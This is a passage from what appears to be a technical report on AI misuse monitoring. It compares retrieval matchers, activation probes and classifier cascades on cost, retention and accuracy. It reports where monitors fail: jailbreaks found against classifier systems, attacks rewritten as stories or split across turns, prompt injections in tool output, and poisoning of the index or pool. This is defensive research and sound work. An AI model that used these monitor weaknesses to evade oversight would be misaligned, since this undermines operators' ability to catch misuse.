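| GTR-base (open weights) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Many other reconstructions were close to the original. None of the health-related instructions came from medical records, and they often followed stock phrases, which may have made them easier to reconstruct. The test covered only one reconstruction method and very short texts, so it doesn't show how much someone could recover from a 1,000-token query. It also didn't include activations, but that is no reason to assume they are safer.

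Adding random noise to stored vectors might hide some of the text, but it changes the distances the monitor relies on. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) gives a method for measuring how much text someone could still recover. Until the operator has run such tests on its own vectors, the pool needs the same encryption, access limits and deletion dates as the conversations.

### Retention limits and zero-retention contracts

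According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. It can keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven years. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. An operator with rules like Anthropic's could keep flagged misuse much longer than normal traffic.

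Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or answers after processing them, with some exceptions. The monitor can still check a query for misuse by comparing it with the misuse pool and then discarding the query's vector. Even then, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results, so keeping a matcher's score might be allowed too. But the operator can't add these customers' queries to a pool of normal use.

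Suppose customers with zero data retention send 5% of the running example's traffic, or 130 million queries a day. If one in 1,000 of those queries is harmless but unlike anything in the pool, the monitor raises 130,000 false alarms a day, five times what a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows across all traffic. All of these false alarms affect the customers with the strictest privacy requirements.

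The two companies have handled this conflict differently. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for its Mythos-class models from June 2026, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, its staff can't read these conversations, and a tamper-proof log records every access. In November, Anthropic began letting enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

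OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across conversations in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. A provider could, in principle, keep a separate pool of normal use in each customer's storage and receive only anomaly scores. But a small customer's pool would hold few examples, and the provider would have to maintain and test many indexes.

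### Synthetic and aggregated pools

A pool of synthetic queries contains no user data, so it can be kept indefinitely and recomputed for any model version. But language models mostly write typical queries, so such a pool is likely to be weakest on rare uses. The only threat that Sangfor's system could not handle was an attack in a language with little training text, where the models that wrote its data were weak. In a synthetic pool of normal use, the same weakness would cause false alarms for speakers of such languages.

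An operator can also aggregate real traffic by storing only the centres of clusters with at least 1,000 queries each, which would reduce the large pool to at most 100,000 vectors, or 0.8 GB. An average over many users probably reveals much less about any one of them. But clusters rarer than one query in 100,000 are lost, and together those can easily exceed the false-alarm budget. Once the texts are deleted, the operator also can't remove one user's contribution, recompute the centres for a new model version or show a reviewer the examples behind a decision.

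### Protecting the index and the pool

The guarantee of a randomised index such as PQR-Search holds only if both new entries and queries are chosen without knowledge of its random rotation. In a synthetic test by Loh and Lee, 67 of 68 searches failed when the entries were tailored to one rotation. With the same entries and 24 newly drawn rotations, the average failure rate was 0.5%, within the 5% limit.

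The operator should keep the random seed secret and also draw a new rotation at scheduled rebuilds. This requires recomputing the codes for all vectors, but not running the texts through the model again.

Automatic insertion can weaken the guarantee without any attacker. If earlier search results decide what enters the pool, the index is no longer independent of its rotation. For exact searches whose distances alone determine the insertions, Loh and Lee prove this limit on the failure probability:

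failure probability ≤ (1 + j) × δ

Here δ is the limit for a single search, and j is the number of earlier searches that have decided updates since the last new rotation. To stay below 1% after 999 such searches, the operator has to set δ to 0.001%. If every live query decided an update, j would reach 2.6 billion in a day. Choosing entries from red-team exercises or random samples avoids the problem, because search results then don't affect which entries are chosen.

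A pool fed from live traffic can also become contaminated, by accident or on purpose. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat because this keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison.

A person can read every addition to a misuse pool that grows by a few hundred examples a week, but not 3.3 million normal queries a day. For those, the operator can run existing classifiers, review new clusters and read a random sample. Limiting how many entries one account can contribute stops a single user from making a kind of query look normal. Recording each entry's source and date lets the operator delete a user's data later.

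Before a new version of the pool goes live, the operator should test it on fixed sets of known attacks and harmless queries. If it detects fewer attacks or raises more false alarms than the previous version, the operator can return to that version, as long as nothing in it has passed its deletion date.

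## Combining retrieval with probes and language-model classifiers

In the running example, an operator that already runs a probe and a language-model classifier can add exact search over a million stored attacks for $88,000 a year. If the search catches half of misuse and its errors are independent of the probe's, it stops about 1,200 more misuse queries a day. No published test shows how independent those errors would be.

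### What a probe costs

A linear probe scores a token by multiplying each number in its activation by a learned weight and adding up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

With weights (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) scores 1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 73%. Training sets the weights so that misuse examples score high and harmless ones low.

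A lookup does almost the same calculation as a probe score for every stored vector, so one lookup takes as much arithmetic as a million probe scores in the small pool and 100 million in the large one. But the probe scores every token, while a matcher may need only one lookup per query. With one lookup for a 1,000-token query, the matcher does 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe for the small pool and 100,000 times as much for the large one.

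| Monitor | Operations for a 1,000-token query |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8.2 million |
| Linear probe on all layers | 377 million |
| Recurrent probe | 688 million |
| One lookup, small pool | 8.2 billion |
| One lookup, large pool | 819 billion |
| Classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 trillion |

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the all-layer figure for an open model with 46 layers. The recurrent probe, which carries information forward from one token to the next, is the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam.

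These counts leave out the work of connecting a monitor to a running model. In the running example, ICP's arithmetic would take about 0.02 of a B300, but when the probe shared a GPU with Beam, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Moving the probe to a separate, fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower. Making up for a 4.8% loss would require about 155 GPUs beyond the 3,070 that read the running example's queries, more than the 56 needed for exact search in the large pool. A matcher that reads activations would have some of the same overhead, so the search estimates for it are probably too low.

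### Cascades in production

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of a two-stage cascade as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless queries that the first stage passes on. In the running example, a classifier with 4 billion parameters costs $25 per million queries it reads. Behind a probe that passes on 10% of traffic, it costs $2.50 per million queries received. In their tests, a probe as the first stage cut costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy. They warn that an attacker may only have to fool the weaker first stage.

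Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses this design against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 55% probe and 45% classifier. The 0.05% of live traffic that it flagged in shadow mode is about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with three earlier versions:

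| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 |

The fortyfold saving is relative to the whole-exchange classifier in the second row. A jailbreak is serious if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that worked on all eight.

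The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in security. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, by the same calculation as for search failures, which is above the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, although the paid testers had found none.

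On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. A retrieval matcher might add another partly independent signal, especially if it used embeddings instead of the activations the probe already uses.

Google DeepMind's Gemini probes screen prompts for cyber misuse. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested clears queries with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

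The separate test sets show where probes are weak. "Best probe" here means the one Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, which finds the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens.

| Error | Averaged linear probe | Best probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
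| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probes were trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much. The 99.1% suggests that any matcher that averages activations over a long query may have the same problem. The last row matters most for security because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of those attacks in a single try, and a patient attacker could do better. In the running example, even the best probe's false-positive rate on coding prompts would mean 18 million false alarms a day.

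Reflection AI's ICP has the strongest published result for a probe used without a second stage. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations where a model uses tools. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model prompted to score each passage. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations.

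Much of ICP's advantage is in locating the harm within a conversation. ICP caught 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, but ICP also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, ICP's lead in catching harmful conversations was larger (80.2% to 64.9%).

On single requests outside a conversation, the language models did better at low false-positive rates. At the stricter threshold, ICP caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam, ICP cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

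Companies also use cascades to watch their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Harm spread over many messages

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language-model monitors on about 6,200 synthetic agent conversations. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In others, a tool's output contains a prompt injection. The table shows results for one open model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

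| What the monitor reads and judges | Split attacks caught | Split attacks first flagged at the right time | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |

"The right time" runs from the agent's first harmful step to the step that achieves the goal. Most mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. For most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

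The benchmark's cost formula shows what the extra context costs:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written per sample

In a conversation with 20 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads the conversation so far at each new message reads 210,000. Caching avoids much of the repeated work. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, Kimi K3 reused 86% of its input from the cache.

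A matcher that uses embeddings has the same problem, because its encoder has to reprocess the history. A matcher that uses activations avoids it, because the deployed model has already processed the earlier messages when it computes the latest activation. This still takes one lookup per message. Pramod and colleagues tested neither probes nor retrieval, so it is unknown whether the nearest stored vectors would reveal a split attack.

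### Comparing the methods

| | Misuse matching | Probe | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million queries | $0.09 (small pool), $2.60 (large pool) | under $0.01 for the arithmetic | $25 with 4 billion parameters |
| Time to cover a new threat | under a day at TikTok | unpublished for a single new threat | about 16 hours to retrain at Sangfor, less if a new prompt is enough |
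| Examples in published systems | 100 to 14,000 | 70,000 prompts to a million passages | none for a prompted model, thousands for a trained one |
| Explanation of an alarm | the closest stored attack | a score for each token | a written reason |
| Unfamiliar attacks | misses most that resemble nothing stored | varies greatly with the training data | usually the most robust |

The number of examples listed for the probe is the number developers used, not the minimum needed. ICP was still improving at a million passages, but an operator can also fit a linear probe to 30 examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a task-specific prompt before reading the activations, because probes used with one need fewer examples and generalise well. The prompt takes extra compute on every query.

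A reviewer can easily check a matcher's explanation by reading the stored attack next to the query. A probe's scores can show which passage triggered the alert but not what is wrong with it. Language models can generate a reason for their verdict, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

Written explanations also take less compute than they used to. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. This takes only a short instruction and a few tokens because the conversation is still in memory. The assessment includes the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse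 that Anthropic's other methods had missed and that anomaly detection might otherwise be used to find.

How well a probe handles unfamiliar input depends heavily on its training data. When Alfano and colleagues trained ICP only on synthetic conversations, it scored 0.70 on conversations from real deployments and outside vendors, where guessing scores 0.5. When they included some of those sources in the training data, it scored 0.84. A matcher's operator would likewise have to add examples from each new source.

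No published test compares a nearest-neighbour matcher with a production-grade probe on the same activations and examples. The prototype-distance study comes closest, but it used embeddings and a simple classifier, while kNNGuard was compared with separate guard models. A useful test would give a matcher and a probe the same 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples of a new threat and compare detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. If the probe does as well as the matcher with 30 examples, matching has little advantage in speed.

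### Three designs in the running example

The designs below share these assumptions:

- The probe passes on 90% of misuse and 10% of harmless queries.
- The matcher searches the small pool exactly. It flags 50% of misuse and 0.1% of harmless queries.
- A classifier with 4 billion parameters makes the final decision. It confirms 95% of the misuse it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless queries.
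- The three monitors' errors are independent.

The 10% and 1% are close to Anthropic's published figures. The matcher's 50% is a guess, since published detection rates range from 3% to 92% at a 1% false-positive rate. Hardware costs follow the earlier estimates, with twice the necessary capacity and at least two GPUs per live stage. They exclude the overhead of reading activations.

| Design | Lookups | Queries sent to classifier | Cost a year | False alarms a day |
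|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and classifier, no retrieval | none | 3,000 a second | $2.4 million | 2.6 million |
| Retrieval on every query, beside the probe | 30,000 a second | about 3,030 a second | $2.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Retrieval on the 10% that the probe passes on | 3,000 a second | about 3 a second | $176,000 | 2,600 |
| Offline retrieval, once a day | 2.6 billion a day | 2.6 million a day | $24,000 extra | 26,000 extra |

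Of the 25,920 misuse queries a day, each design loses some at every stage:

| | No retrieval | Every query | The probe's 10% | Offline search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost at the probe | 2,592 | 1,296 (missed by probe and matcher) | 2,592 | – |
| Lost at the matcher | – | – | 11,664 | 12,960 |
| Lost at the classifier | 1,166 | 1,231 | 583 | 648 |
| Detected | 22,162 | 23,393 | 11,081 | 12,312, up to a day late |

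With retrieval on every query, the classifier receives every query that the probe or the matcher flags. The matcher can only add detections, and it adds 1,231 a day. That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the probe and the matcher catch attacks independently. It could range from zero, if the matcher catches only attacks that the probe also catches, to about 2,460, if it catches every attack that the probe misses. The extra cost would be $2.5 million a year with the large pool, instead of $88,000.

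When retrieval is placed behind the probe, the matcher discards half of the misuse that reaches it, but the classifier processes far fewer queries and false alarms fall about a thousandfold. That figure is too favourable, because harmless queries that the probe flags are probably more likely than average to resemble a stored attack. If the probe also flagged every harmless query that the matcher flags, there would be about 26,000 false alarms a day. An operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but no published test shows which method would miss more misuse.

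The probe saves nothing on searches of the small pool, which need two GPUs either way. For the large pool, it cuts the number of GPUs from 56 to eight and the search cost from $2.5 million to about $350,000 a year.

The operator can avoid the matcher's losses by using the matcher to supply examples to the classifier, as Class-RAG does. The classifier then reads all 3,000 queries a second, each with its four nearest examples. The longer prompts can cost far more than the search. Four 100-token excerpts would raise the classifier's cost from $2.4 million to $3.3 million a year, and four full 1,000-token examples would raise it to nearly $12 million.

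The order of the stages matters most when a threat is new. Suppose 1,000 queries a day use a new kind of attack, and the probe forwards only 30% of them because it was not trained on that attack. The matcher still catches half because the operator has added examples to the pool.

| Design | New attacks detected a day |
|---|---|
| Probe and classifier, no retrieval | 285 |
| Retrieval beside the probe | about 620 |
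| Retrieval behind the probe | about 140 |

A matcher that runs after the probe can't catch the 700 attacks that the probe clears, and the main reason to have a matcher is to cover new threats quickly. The example also assumes that the classifier recognises the new attacks it receives, which may require a new prompt.

Offline retrieval does not stop any queries before the model answers. The operator saves one vector per query and searches the day's traffic overnight. The search takes about seven GPU-hours with the small pool, and classifying the 2.6 million matches takes another six. The $24,000 figure applies if the operator can rent GPUs by the hour at the reserved price, and it excludes storage for 21 TB of vectors a day. With the large pool, the search alone would cost about $1.2 million a year.

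Offline retrieval, run in addition to the live probe and classifier, finds the same 1,231 attacks a day that the probe missed and live retrieval would have stopped. The operator can still act against the accounts involved and retrain the probe on these attacks, which are more useful for retraining than attacks it already catches. OpenAI's related method, LASER, combines logistic classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find conversations worth using in safety evaluations.

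Offline search also lets staff who confirm a new attack compare it with every saved query from the past 30 days to see who used it earlier. With 30 examples of the attack, the arithmetic would take one B300 about 20 seconds, but reading the 640 TB of saved vectors would take much longer. Storing the vectors as 1-bit codes would reduce them to 40 TB. The search can't cover customers with zero-retention contracts.
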